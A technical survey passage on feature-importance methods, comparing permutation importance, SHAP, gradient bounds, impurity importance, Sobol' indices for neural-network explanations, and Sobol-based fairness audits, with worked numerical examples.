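Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance. A t-test on it produces too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated. Keeping the ten highest-ranked features does not limit false discoveries either, whichever measure is used to rank them. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that combines importance measures with statistical inference.

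### Do retraining and permuting measure the same thing?

Christoph Molnar, in a 2025 textbook that Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote, distinguishes conditional permutation from LOCO. Conditional permutation involves only the model at hand, while LOCO involves several models and so describes the learning algorithm and how training responds to a missing feature.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that a model is a stand-in for the regression function, and that both methods estimate the same property of that function, the total index. They therefore call the division between variance-based and error-based measures artificial, since the dependence on y is implicit in m. They accept that refitting changes the estimation procedure in practice. On daily bike-rental data, retraining, averaging out and conditional permutation gave similar values and rankings for gradient boosting, random forests, neural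 networks and support vector regression, though LOCO varied more between runs.

The equivalence holds for conditional permutation when the model is close to m. For the faulty model f = x1 + x2, permutation gives importances of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2, while replacing f with the best model that omits the feature gives 0 and −1. A bank that wants to know how its current model depends on a feature should not retrain, because retraining produces a different model. A scientist studying the data can use either method and should choose the one with the smaller estimation error.

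### Can permutation importance detect a redundant feature?

A feature is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about y beyond what the other features provide. It can still be associated with y, for example if it duplicates a useful feature. Ewald and colleagues argue that ordinary permutation importance cannot detect conditional irrelevance, because shuffling x_j breaks its links with the other features as well as its link with y.

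In their counterexample, x2 is an exact copy of x1 and y is unrelated to both. The model f = x1 − x2 always predicts 0, the best possible prediction, and has an error of 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 3, so the permutation importance of x1 is 2 even though x1 is unrelated to y.

Their simulation with 10,000 rows gave a similar result. The outcome was x4 + x5 + x4x5 plus noise, x4 was a noisy copy of x3, and x2 was a nearly exact copy of x1. A linear model with interactions learned the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2, which nearly cancel on real rows. Shuffling x1 or x2 destroyed the cancellation, so both appeared relevant under permutation importance.

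Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue the opposite. If the model equals m and the noise is independent of the features, permutation importance is the mean squared change in m when x_j is shuffled. It is zero only if m does not depend on x_j, which under these assumptions means that x_j is conditionally irrelevant. A model that predicts well does not need a redundant feature, so training filters it out before any shuffling. They attribute the 0.36 term to poor estimation under near-perfect correlation, and their theory excludes features that are exact functions of others.

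Ewald and colleagues' simulation partly supports this reading. Permutation importance identified x4 and x5, the two features in the formula. It did not identify x3, which is associated with y but redundant once x4 is known. A measure of plain association would have identified x3 as well.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also added an artificial irrelevant feature to the bike-rental data that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features. Its permutation importance was about zero. In simulations with correlations up to 0.9, irrelevant features had negligible importance in most kinds of model, but sometimes had small positive importance in neural networks and nearest-neighbour models.

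Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right about the regression function, but Ewald and colleagues are also right that a fitted model can differ from it in ways that shuffling magnifies. Hooker and Mentch's forest, trained on 200 rows with an irrelevant x2, is an example. An analyst has only the fitted model, so a positive permutation importance for a highly correlated feature is weak evidence that the feature adds anything.

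Conditional permutation gives stronger evidence. As with Sobol-CPI, a correct conditional redraw of an irrelevant feature leaves the expected error of any model unchanged, however bad the model. Apart from sampling error, a nonzero value therefore shows that x_j adds information. But a feature that adds information can still get a value of zero. If it affects only the spread of y and not its average, the best model under squared error does not use it, and both kinds of permutation give it zero.

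## Comparison with averaged SHAP values, gradients and other summaries

Many tools for explaining models average SHAP values, gradients, or the improvements from a tree model's splits, rather than reporting a variance or a rise in error. When the features are independent, one can compare each of these averages with the variance components to see where the rankings differ. The features below are independent unless a correlation is given.

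### SHAP values for one prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides a single prediction among the features. For the input x, the value of a feature group u is the distance by which the average output moves when one fixes the features in u:

v_x(u) = E[f(X) | x_u] − μ

The SHAP value s_j(x) of feature j is its Shapley value in this game, so the SHAP values of all features add up to f(x) − μ. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* describes the usual computation, which mixes the input with a "baseline" row in every possible way and averages the results over many baselines. With three features, each baseline gives eight mixtures.

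The average output given x_u is a sum of functional ANOVA terms, and the Shapley value splits each term equally among its members:

s_j(x) = the sum of f_u(x_u)/|u| over all sets u that contain x_j

In the running model, f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, this gives

s_1(x) = x1 + x1x2/2 + x1x2x3/3

For the input (1, 2, 0), the output is 5, and the three SHAP values are 2, 3 and 0.

The terms in a SHAP value can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. When x2 = −2 and x3 = 0, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 − x1 = 0 for every value of x1, although the output, −2 − x1, depends on x1. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls this a cancelling effect, in which a feature's positive and negative contributions to different groups offset each other. Shapley effects avoid it because adding a feature to a group never reduces the explained variance.

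### Mean absolute SHAP and variance shares

Each feature's SHAP values average to zero over the population, as *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) points out, so the usual global summary is the average of their absolute values.

For the linear model 3x1 + x2 with standard normal features, the SHAP values are 3x1 and x2. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the mean absolute SHAP values are about 2.39 and 0.80. The variance components are 9 and 1.

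| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Share | Variance component | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.39 | 75% | 9 | 90% |
| x2 | 0.80 | 25% | 1 | 10% |

Both measures rank x1 first, but mean absolute SHAP grows in proportion to the coefficient, while variance grows in proportion to its square. Mean absolute SHAP has the units of the output, so one can say that a feature typically moves a predicted house price by $12,000, which is easier to grasp than a variance in squared dollars.

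Shares of mean absolute SHAP are harder to interpret, because the mean absolute values do not add up to any measure of how much the output varies. Suppose we replace the term 3x1 with the sum of nine independent standard normal features. This sum has the same distribution as 3x1 and still accounts for 90% of the variance. But the combined share of mean absolute SHAP rises from 75% for x1 to 90% for the nine features, only because the same variation is now split among more features.

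The two measures can also rank features in opposite orders. Let f = x1 + x2, where x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x1 is 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise 20 or −20 with equal probability. The variances are 4 for x1 and 1 for x2, while the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.2 and 1. The variance ranking suits a user who worries about rare, large movements, and the SHAP ranking suits one who cares about the typical prediction.

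Mean absolute SHAP values also differ from Sobol' indices in how they handle interactions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that main effects and interactions can cancel inside the absolute value, using the example x1 + x2 + 2x1x2. With independent standard normal features, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1x2, whose mean absolute value is 0.93. Taking the absolute value of each term before adding them, an alternative the paper suggests, gives 1.43. Squaring avoids this problem on average because the terms are uncorrelated, so the mean square of x1 + x1x2 is 1 + 1 = 2.

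In practice the rankings are often close. Ferrere and colleagues compared estimated functional ANOVA main effects with SHAP-based importance and found strong overall agreement across their data sets and model types.

### Recovering Shapley effects from SHAP values

The variance of a feature's SHAP value can differ from its Shapley effect. For f = x1x2, each SHAP value is x1x2/2, with variance 1/4, but each Shapley effect is 1/2. The two variances add up to half of the output variance. The other half comes from the covariance between the two SHAP values, which are identical in this example.

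The Shapley effect is instead the covariance between the SHAP value and the output:

φ_j = Cov(s_j(X), f(X))

This follows from expanding s_j and f into functional ANOVA terms. Different terms are uncorrelated, so only matching pairs contribute to the covariance. The term f_u has weight 1/|u| in s_j and weight 1 in f, so it contributes σ²_u/|u|. Summing over all sets u that contain x_j gives the Shapley effect. In the variance of s_j, the weight 1/|u| appears twice, so each term contributes σ²_u/|u|², which undercounts every interaction. For x1 in the running model, the covariance is the Shapley effect of 11/6, while the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 = 49/36.

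An analyst who already has SHAP values for a representative sample can estimate the Shapley effects without running the model again, by multiplying each SHAP value by f(x) − μ and averaging the products over the sample for each feature.

When features are correlated, the covariance between a feature's SHAP value and the model output still equals its Shapley effect if SHAP fills in missing features from their conditional distribution, because the covariance between E[f(X) | x_u] and f(X) is the lower index L_u. The identity fails if SHAP uses the marginal distribution instead. For a linear model, the covariances are then the indices of Hooker's generalised decomposition, which can be negative, unlike Shapley effects.

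A Shapley effect can also be computed as an average of contributions from each row. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* squares the group value v_x(u) before applying the Shapley rule. The average of this square over all inputs is L_u, so the resulting Shapley values average to the Shapley effects. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, recommend plotting these row-by-row values before averaging them, because the plot shows whether a feature matters everywhere or only in one region.

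### Can one discard a feature with zero average SHAP?

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a feature with an aggregate SHAP value of zero isn't always safe to discard when features are correlated and SHAP uses marginal filling-in. In its counterexample, the values of two features lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is 0 at every point of the ring, yet the model depends on that feature. This is possible because marginal filling-in also evaluates the model off the ring, where no data occur, so one can choose the model's outputs there to cancel the SHAP values on the ring. The paper found suitable outputs with a linear program.

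This cannot happen with independent features. If a feature's SHAP value is always 0, its covariance with the output is 0, and so is the feature's Shapley effect. Every variance component involving the feature is then 0, and so is the feature's total index.

### Gradients as an upper bound

For a very small change in the input, a SHAP value is approximately the model's derivative times the change in the feature, as Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti show. Averaging derivatives over the input distribution gives another family of global measures. Researchers studying neural networks and researchers studying simulators developed such averages independently. The most common one is the mean squared gradient:

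ν_j = E[(∂f/∂x_j)²]

Sobol' and Sergei Kucherenko connected it to the total index in 2009. In its general form, the result is

T_j ≤ C_j · ν_j

where C_j is a constant that depends only on the distribution of x_j. For a normal feature, C_j is its variance. For a feature uniform between 0 and 1, it is 1/π².

The bound follows from treating f as a function of x_j alone, with all the other features fixed. A Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of this function by C_j times its mean squared derivative. Averaging both sides over the fixed values gives T_j ≤ C_j · ν_j.

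The constant also cancels the feature's units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the squared gradient by a million and divides the variance by a million, so their product stays the same. Raw gradients can't be used to rank features measured in different units.

The bound is exact in the running model, where the mean squared gradients and the total indices are both 3, 3 and 2. This is because the model is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, and the bound is exact for linear functions of a normal feature.

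A small, fast ripple shows how badly the bound can mislead. Consider

f = x1 + 0.1 sin(100x2)

with standard normal features. The second term never moves the output by more than 0.1 and has a variance of 0.005, about 0.5% of the total. Its derivative is 10 cos(100x2), with a mean square of 50. The bound is therefore 10,000 times the total index, and the mean squared gradient puts x2 far ahead of x1, whose value is 1.

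A small upper bound therefore proves that a feature is unimportant, but a feature with a large upper bound may be unimportant too. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, also report that rankings by the mean squared gradient and by the total index agree only for linear and nearly linear models, and can be very different for highly non-linear ones. They give lower bounds on the total index as well. For a normal feature with mean 0, the total index is at least the feature's variance times the square of its mean gradient. The lower and upper bounds are 1 and 3 for x1 in the running model, and practically 0 and 50 for the ripple. A gap as wide as the ripple's is a warning against relying on gradients.

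Gradients take much less computation than Sobol' indices when a model has thousands of inputs. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train neural networks, computes all d derivatives with at most four to six times the computation of one model run. Jansen's estimator for Sobol' indices needs d + 1 runs per draw.

The usefulness of the bound depends on its constant. A general formula that covers many distributions gives constants of about 6.3 for a standard normal feature and 1 for a uniform one, while the best possible values are 1 and 0.10. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) therefore derives sharper constants for common distributions. Weighting the squared gradient by where x_j lies in its range can also tighten the bound. For a linear function of a uniform feature, the unweighted bound is about 22% too high, and the weight x_j(1 − x_j)/2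 makes it exact. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) extends such weights to other distributions.

### The derivative-based Shapley value

Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, combine gradients with the Shapley rule. Their measure, DerSHAP, gives feature j the score

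ν_j + ½ · (the sum of |E[∂f/∂x_j · ∂f/∂x_k]| over all other features k)

It needs only averages of products of first derivatives, so the work does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

The products do not account for interactions between pairs of features, although Duan and Ökten say they do. The linear model 3x1 + x2 has no interactions, yet its product term is 3. This makes the scores 10.5 and 2.5, or 81% and 19%, whereas the mean squared gradients alone would give 90% and 10%. The function x1x2 consists entirely of an interaction, yet its product term is 0, because its derivatives x2 and x1 are uncorrelated with mean 0. The term measures whether two slopes tend to have the same or opposite signs. A derivative-based measure of interaction needs second derivatives, like the crossed measures of Roustant and colleagues.

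Duan and Ökten first compared DerSHAP with activity scores, which summarize the directions in which the gradient is largest. When activity scores use every direction, they equal the mean squared gradient. In a model of HIV infection with 27 inputs, both methods identified the same four inputs as most important. Another input had an activity score below 5% and a DerSHAP value above 5%, so an analyst who freezes inputs below 5% would freeze it based on its activity score but not its DerSHAP value.

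For a support vector regression model of Boston house prices, DerSHAP and KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by regression, both ranked the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents highest. They agreed on the third and fourth features only when KernelSHAP used 490 rows instead of 50. KernelSHAP then took 3.7 hours, while DerSHAP took 6.8 seconds.

For gradient boosting, the methods disagreed even with 490 rows. DerSHAP gave almost no importance to the distance from employment centres, while KernelSHAP gave it a noticeable amount. This is probably because boosted trees produce step functions, whose derivative is zero except at the jumps. Duan and Ökten estimated derivatives by increasing a feature by one millionth. Very few of the 10,000 draws are close enough to a jump to cross it with that step, and those that do give very large slopes. Gradient measures are therefore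 unsuitable for tree models, but Sobol' indices and Shapley effects work for them without modification.

### Impurity importance in tree models

Impurity importance, also called mean decrease in impurity, is a feature importance measure specific to tree models. Each split in a regression tree divides the rows into two groups and reduces the variance of the outcome within them. The measure adds up these reductions over all splits on a feature, weighting each by the number of rows that reach the split, and averages the total over the trees. It requires no extra computation after training.

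The reductions in a tree add up to the variance that the tree explains, so impurity importance looks like a variance decomposition. Bénard and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Erwan Scornet that impurity importance is consistent when the regression function is additive and the features are independent, and ill-defined otherwise. Under those conditions each feature has a single variance component and shares no variance with other features, so its lower index, total index and Shapley effect all equal that component.

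With an interaction, the division depends on the order of the splits. Let x1 and x2 each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the outcome be

1.1x1 + x2 + x1x2

The tree splits first on x1 because that reduces the variance by 1.21, while splitting first on x2 would reduce it by 1. The later splits on x2 remove the remaining variance of 2.

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower index | 1.21 | 1 |
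| Shapley effect | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Total index | 2.21 | 2 |
| Impurity importance of one full tree | 1.21 | 2 |

Every variance-based index ranks x1 first, but impurity importance ranks x2 first. The tree splits on x1 first because x1 has the stronger main effect, and impurity importance then credits the whole interaction to x2. In a forest that considers a random selection of features at each split, some trees split on x1 first and others on x2, but the mix depends on the forest's settings as well as the function.

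### Features that change the distribution but not the mean

Sobol' indices measure uncertainty in the output only by its variance. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* lists this as a possible disadvantage, since other aspects of the output's distribution may carry additional information.

The delta index, which Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007, compares the whole distribution of the output when x_j is known with its distribution when x_j is unknown. For each value of x_j, it takes half the area between the two probability density curves, then averages the result over the values of x_j. The index lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the output's distribution is the same for every value of x_j.

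Suppose a feature s is 1 or 3 with equal probability and the output is s × z, where z is standard normal. The output has mean 0 for both values of s, so the lower index of s is 0. But the output's standard deviation is three times as large when s = 3 as when s = 1, and the delta index of s is about 0.24.

If z is another feature of the model, the total index detects s, with a value of 1, or 20% of the output variance of 5. If z is random noise in a real outcome, the regression function is 0 everywhere, so all its Sobol' indices and Shapley effects are 0 and miss s entirely. The delta index of s for the outcome is still 0.24. An insurer, for example, may need to know which customers have unpredictable claims, even if their average claims are the same as everyone else's.

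The delta index also detects changes in the tails, but it weights them by probability, not size. Let f = x1 + 1000x2, where x1 is standard normal and x2 is 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Then x2 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, but its delta index is only 0.002. Variance is the better measure in this case for someone concerned about rare disasters.

Delta indices also do not add up to a total. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti mention work from 2020 that makes the shares add up by applying the Shapley rule to a whole-distribution measure of this kind.

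### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

A classifier has several possible outputs. Many classifiers compute log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and convert them into a probability p, which a user may compare with a threshold to make a decision. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of an interaction separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds, because an interaction can be absent on one scale and present on another.

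Suppose a loan has log-odds of default of −6 when neither of two independent risk factors is present. Each factor adds 3 and is present in half of applicants. The lender rejects applicants whose probability of default is above 40%.

| Output | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Share of variance from the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −3 | 0 | 0% |
| Logarithm of the probability | −6.00 | −3.05 | −0.69 | 0.6% |
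| Probability | 0.2% | 4.7% | 50% | 25% |
| Rejection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

The model is the same in every row. Converting the output changes its variance components and therefore every index built from them.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, measured a similar effect on mean absolute SHAP. They simulated a million inputs to a logistic model with two independent normal features. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 5 and 1, the first feature was 5.00 times as important as the second for log-odds, 6.41 times for probabilities and 6.26 times for decisions. With standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.01, the ratio was 5.00 for both log-odds and probabilities, because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is almost straight over such a short range.

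For a single input, a feature's SHAP values for log-odds and for probabilities can have opposite signs. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 and average log-odds of 1, this happened in 10.7% of inputs. A feature at its mean has a SHAP value of 0 for log-odds, but a positive value for probabilities in this setting. Learning the feature reduces the uncertainty about the log-odds, which raises the average probability when the average log-odds are above 0.

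*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining log-odds, because models often add feature effects on that scale but not on the probability scale. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output the user acts on. Their advice is better for measuring importance, because changes from 50% to 99% and from 99% to 99.99% are almost equally large in log-odds, but few lenders would care equally about both. Log-odds remain useful for studying how the model combines features. The delta index is the same for log-odds and probabilities, since no one-to-one conversion of the output changes it. It does change when a threshold converts probabilities into decisions, because many different probabilities then produce the same decision.

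## Uses on neural networks, concepts and fairness audits

Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Mean dimension is the variance-weighted average number of features in a function's ANOVA terms. The estimates differed greatly depending on whether they used the network's probabilities or the values from which those probabilities are computed.

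### The mean dimension of a digit classifier

Hoyt and Owen trained the network on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it correctly classified 98.5% of 10,000 new images. The network computes ten values, one per digit, from the 28 × 28 = 784 pixels of each image. A final softmax step exponentiates these values and rescales them into probabilities.

The pixels of real images are far from independent, so Hoyt and Owen tried 13 artificial distributions with independent pixels. One makes each pixel black or white at random, and another gives it a random shade of grey. A third copies each pixel's shade from the same position in a real image, chosen at random separately for each pixel. The other ten do the same with images of a single digit. Hoyt and Owen consider these ten the most relevant, though each pixel of an artificial 7 still comes from a separately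 chosen real 7.

Before softmax, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92 for every digit and every distribution (the abstract gives the upper end as 2.0). Even at 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for at most 0.92/99 of the variance, or about 0.9%. Although there are more than 10^236 sets of pixels, most of the variance comes from single pixels and interactions among two or three.

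After softmax, the mean dimension is higher and depends heavily on the input distribution. For the probability of a 0, it was 3.5 with pixels from images of 0 and 36.1 with pixels from images of 1. For the probability of a 1, the two kinds of random noise gave estimates of 936 and 4,109, which are impossible with only 784 pixels. That probability hardly varies on noise, so the estimate divides by a tiny variance. Softmax adds interactions because its exponentials turn sums into products, just as converting log-odds into probabilities created an interaction in the loan example.

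The stability before softmax is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about real images because all 13 distributions have independent pixels. The estimates also took a lot of computation, since a million draws with 784 pixels require nearly 800 million runs of the network. *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) describes the amount of computation as a major drawback of the mean dimension.

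### Architecture, activation and training

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, investigated where the interactions come from. New interactions arise in the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. Most layers compute weighted sums, which create no new interactions. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, and tanh, which smoothly squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1. In untrained networks with random weights and 200 independent normal inputs, the mean dimension averaged 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh.

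Training can remove this difference. Hahn and colleagues trained networks on the Ishigami function, which has a mean dimension of 1.24, and the trained networks' mean dimension was close to that value with either activation. In a network that imitated a simulator of nuclear waste disposal, the mean dimension rose during the first 40 passes through the training data and then levelled off at about 2. The prediction error also levelled off.

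They also compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. To reduce the correlation between pixels, they described each photograph by its principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of pixels. The output was minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The mean dimension was 2.97 for LeNet-5, a small early network, 5.55 for DenseNet-121 and 7.91 for ResNet-101. A second experiment varied the depth of the ResNet:

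| Layers in the ResNet | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.14 | 22.4% |
| 34 | 6.29 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 7.65 | 21.0% |
| 101 | 8.06 | 21.2% |
| 152 | 7.80 | 22.2% |

Hahn and colleagues suggest that the plateau after 50 layers might indicate how complex a network the problem needs. The evidence for this is weak, because the test errors in the table differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, while the ResNet-101 in the first experiment had an error of 19.2%, two points below that of the ResNet-101 in the table.

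The effect of the activation function is also inconsistent, since LeNet-5's final mean dimension was higher with tanh (3.18) than with ReLU (2.69). Some of its layers averaged as low as 0.79, although the mean dimension cannot be below 1 when features are independent. This is probably because principal components are uncorrelated but still dependent. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing these networks with each other, but not with Hoyt and Owen's, which use other features and outputs.

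### Explaining one image with random masks

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used total indices to find out which parts of a single image lead a network to its classification. Their Sobol attribution method works as follows:

1. Divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid, which gives 121 regions.
2. Draw a mask, which consists of 121 independent numbers between 0 and 1, from a quasi-random sequence.
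3. Multiply the pixels of each region by its number. A 1 leaves the region unchanged, and a 0 turns it black.
4. Run the network on the masked image and record its score for the class in question.
5. Repeat this for 32 pairs of masks and their hybrids, 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs in all, and compute each region's total index with Jansen's estimator.
6. Display the indices as a heat map over the image.

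The image stays fixed, and only the masks are random. A region's total index therefore measures the variance that masking causes in the score of this image only. Because the masks are independent by design, the theory for independent features applies. But the masked images may be unlike anything in the training data, so the main objection to marginal filling-in also applies.

An older method, occlusion, covers one region at a time and can miss regions that can substitute for each other. Suppose a network recognises a cat from either eye, with a score of 1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2), where m1 and m2 are the mask values of the two eyes. Covering one eye leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives neither eye any importance. With uniformly distributed mask values, each eye has a total index of 4/7. But each eye also has a total index of 4/7 in a network that needs both eyes, with a score of m1m2, so the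 heat map gives the eyes the same values in both cases. The heat map also doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score, so Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion.

In 2021, the main competitor that needed only a network's outputs was RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the resulting scores. One test greyed out the pixels of 2,000 images in order of importance and measured how fast the class score fell. Lower results were better. The Sobol method beat RISE on all four networks, scoring 0.121 against RISE's 0.127 on ResNet50V2. Integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's gradients, scored 0.123 on ResNet50V2 and beat the Sobol method on the other three networks. In a separate speed test, the Sobol method took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2.

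With only 32 draws, each index is a rough estimate, but a heat map depends mainly on ranking the regions correctly. In a test with 49 regions, the ranking after 1,000 runs had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000, compared with 0.65 for RISE. The ranking therefore settles quickly, but it could still be wrong.

The method did less well on text. For film reviews classified by the language model BERT, leaving out one word at a time scored 0.531, while the Sobol method scored 0.662, or 0.598 with signs (lower is better). Fel and colleagues attribute this to masks that removed half of the words on average. With masks that removed far fewer, the score improved to 0.527.

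The more serious problem, which Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability*, is that such heat maps did little to help people understand a model in complex cases, although they were good enough to reveal biases in simple ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a heat map shows which parts of the image affect the network's output, but not what the network detects there.

### Ranking learned concepts

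*CRAFT* (2022), which Fel developed with other colleagues, replaces image regions with concepts. Each concept is a direction in the network's activations that recurs across images and may correspond to something like fur or ears.

The method runs a set of images of one class through part of the network and collects the activations in a table A, with one row per image. It then approximates A by a product of two smaller non-negative tables, A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how strongly each concept is present in one image. To rank the concepts, the method multiplies the entries of U by random mask values, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network on them. It computes the total index of a concept in the same way as for an image region. *COCKATIEL* (2023) also ranks concepts this way, but in text classifiers.

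The result for a single image is local, like a heat map. Averaging the results over a representative sample of a class gives a global measure for that class. For the average to be a global measure for the whole model, the sample must cover the whole input distribution.

Even then, an index computed by masking differs from a Sobol' index computed over the data. Suppose the score is 5c1 + c2, where concept c1 has strength 1 in every image and c2 varies from image to image. Over the data, c1 has an index of 0 because it never changes. Under masking, c1 has an index of 25/26 in an image where c2 is also 1. Masking can therefore give a high index to a concept that the score relies on, even if that concept contributes nothing to the differences between images.

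Fel reports that Sobol' indices ranked concepts better than earlier scores in deletion and insertion tests on over 100,000 images. The best-known earlier score, TCAV, is the share of images whose class score rises when one moves the activations slightly towards the concept. It ignores the size of the rise. If only a linear layer follows those activations, the class score changes in the same direction for every image, so every concept gets a TCAV score of either 0% or 100% and TCAV can hardly rank them.

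Total indices rank the concepts, but with a linear layer and the score before softmax as the output, sorting the concepts' contributions to the score by absolute size gives the same order for an image without any masking. This is because each concept's total index in that image is proportional to the square of its contribution. The advantage of total indices over TCAV is therefore not evidence that the ranking needs a variance decomposition. Such evidence would require comparing total indices with contribution sizes at an earlier layer, where concepts can interact.

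*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Sobol' ranking of concepts but changes how they are found. It penalises any difference between the network's predictions from the original activations and from the rebuilt ones, which matters because the index describes the rebuilt ones. In a test on train images that the network had classified correctly, it still recognised all of the trains from FACE's rebuilt activations but only 40% from CRAFT's. A ranking of CRAFT's concepts would therefore partly explain predictions that the network did not make from the original activations.

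When Bhusal and colleagues removed the most important concepts first on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT 0.752, where higher is better. Both methods rank concepts by Sobol' indices, so the difference is evidence for FACE's new way of extracting concepts rather than for the indices. The extraction method can also change which concept ranks first. For rabbits, the top concept was the head with CRAFT and the fur on the body with FACE. Bhusal and colleagues have not tested whether people understand FACE's concepts better.

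### Fairness audits with four indices

In a fairness audit, the feature of interest is a protected attribute s, such as sex or ethnicity. A model can depend on it directly or through proxies, which are other features x that carry information about s. Clément Bénesse and colleagues, in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use four indices to separate these routes:

| Index of s | What it measures | Includes proxies | Includes interactions |
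|---|---|---|---|
| Lower index | Variance of the average output given s | yes | no |
| Full total index | Variance when s changes and x shifts with it | yes | yes |
| Independent lower index | Variance of the average output given the part of s that x does not predict | no | no |
| Total index | Variance when s changes and x stays fixed | no | yes |

For f = 0.7x + 0.3s, where x and s are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, the first two indices for s are each 53% of the variance of f, and the last two are each 9%. Most of the influence of s therefore comes from its correlation with x.

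Two of the indices match common definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires every group to have the same distribution of outputs, which for a yes-or-no decision means a lower index of 0. Avoiding disparate treatment requires people who differ only in s to get the same output, which means a total index of 0.

Bénesse and colleagues also state that the full total index is never smaller than the total index, and that a full total index of 0 means there is no causal path from s to the output. Neither claim holds in general. Suppose x and s have a correlation of 0.9 and f = x − 0.9s. The output is the part of x that s does not predict, so the lower index and the full total index of s are both 0. But the output still changes with s when x is fixed, and the total index is 81%. This model uses the protected attribute to cancel out its proxy. It satisfies statistical parity but treats people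 differently because of s, so an auditor has to decide which definition of fairness applies.

### An audit of income predictions

For real data, Bénesse and colleagues switch to Cramér–von Mises indices. They compute the lower or total index of whether the output lies below a threshold, then average that index over thresholds. If the output is itself a yes-or-no decision, only one threshold matters, and the indices equal the decision's lower and total indices.

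One fairness audit applied two kinds of Sobol' index to a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the Adult data set of 48,842 people. Capital gains, education, age and occupation had a notable direct influence. The gap between the two indices, which indicates influence through other features, was largest for age and also important for sex, so deleting the sex column would not make the predictions fair. Ethnicity had a lower index than sex. This agrees with an earlier study that compared the groups' rates of favourable predictions as a ratio, where 1 means parity. The ratio was 0.34 to 0.37 for sex and 0.54 to 0.63 for ethnic origin.

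A small variance share is not sufficient evidence of fairness, particularly towards a small minority. Suppose a lender approves 30% of one group and 10% of another. The ratio of approval rates is one third, far below the benchmark of 0.8 that US regulators use for hiring. If the groups are equally large, the lower index for group membership is only 6%. If the disadvantaged group makes up 2% of applicants, the index falls to 0.4%, although each member of the group is treated just as badly.

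The results also depend on which output is analysed. Bénesse and colleagues studied the risk-of-reoffending scores that COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, gave 7,214 defendants. Ethnicity had almost no influence on the score but did influence its error, measured against who reoffended within two years.

### Shapley–Owen effects and combined attributes

A model can seem fair for each of two attributes because their lower indices are 0, yet still be unfair for their combination, as with the pure interaction x1x2. In *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, Ruess (2024) proposes auditing such combinations with the Shapley measure for feature sets that Rabitti and Borgonovo also studied.

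Ruess's example has three inputs, each an independent fair coin flip. The decision equals x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. For instance, x1 could be an applicant's group, with a lender who judges one group by x2 and the other by x3.

| Share of variance | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower index | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Shapley effect | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Total index | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(Ruess gives half this Shapley effect for x1, but the three shares must add up to 100%.) The lender approves half of each group, so statistical parity holds and the lower index of x1 is 0. But x2 and x3 differ for half of the applicants, who would get the opposite decision in the other group, and the total index of 50% reflects this. The Shapley effect lies halfway between the two indices and corresponds to neither definition of fairness.

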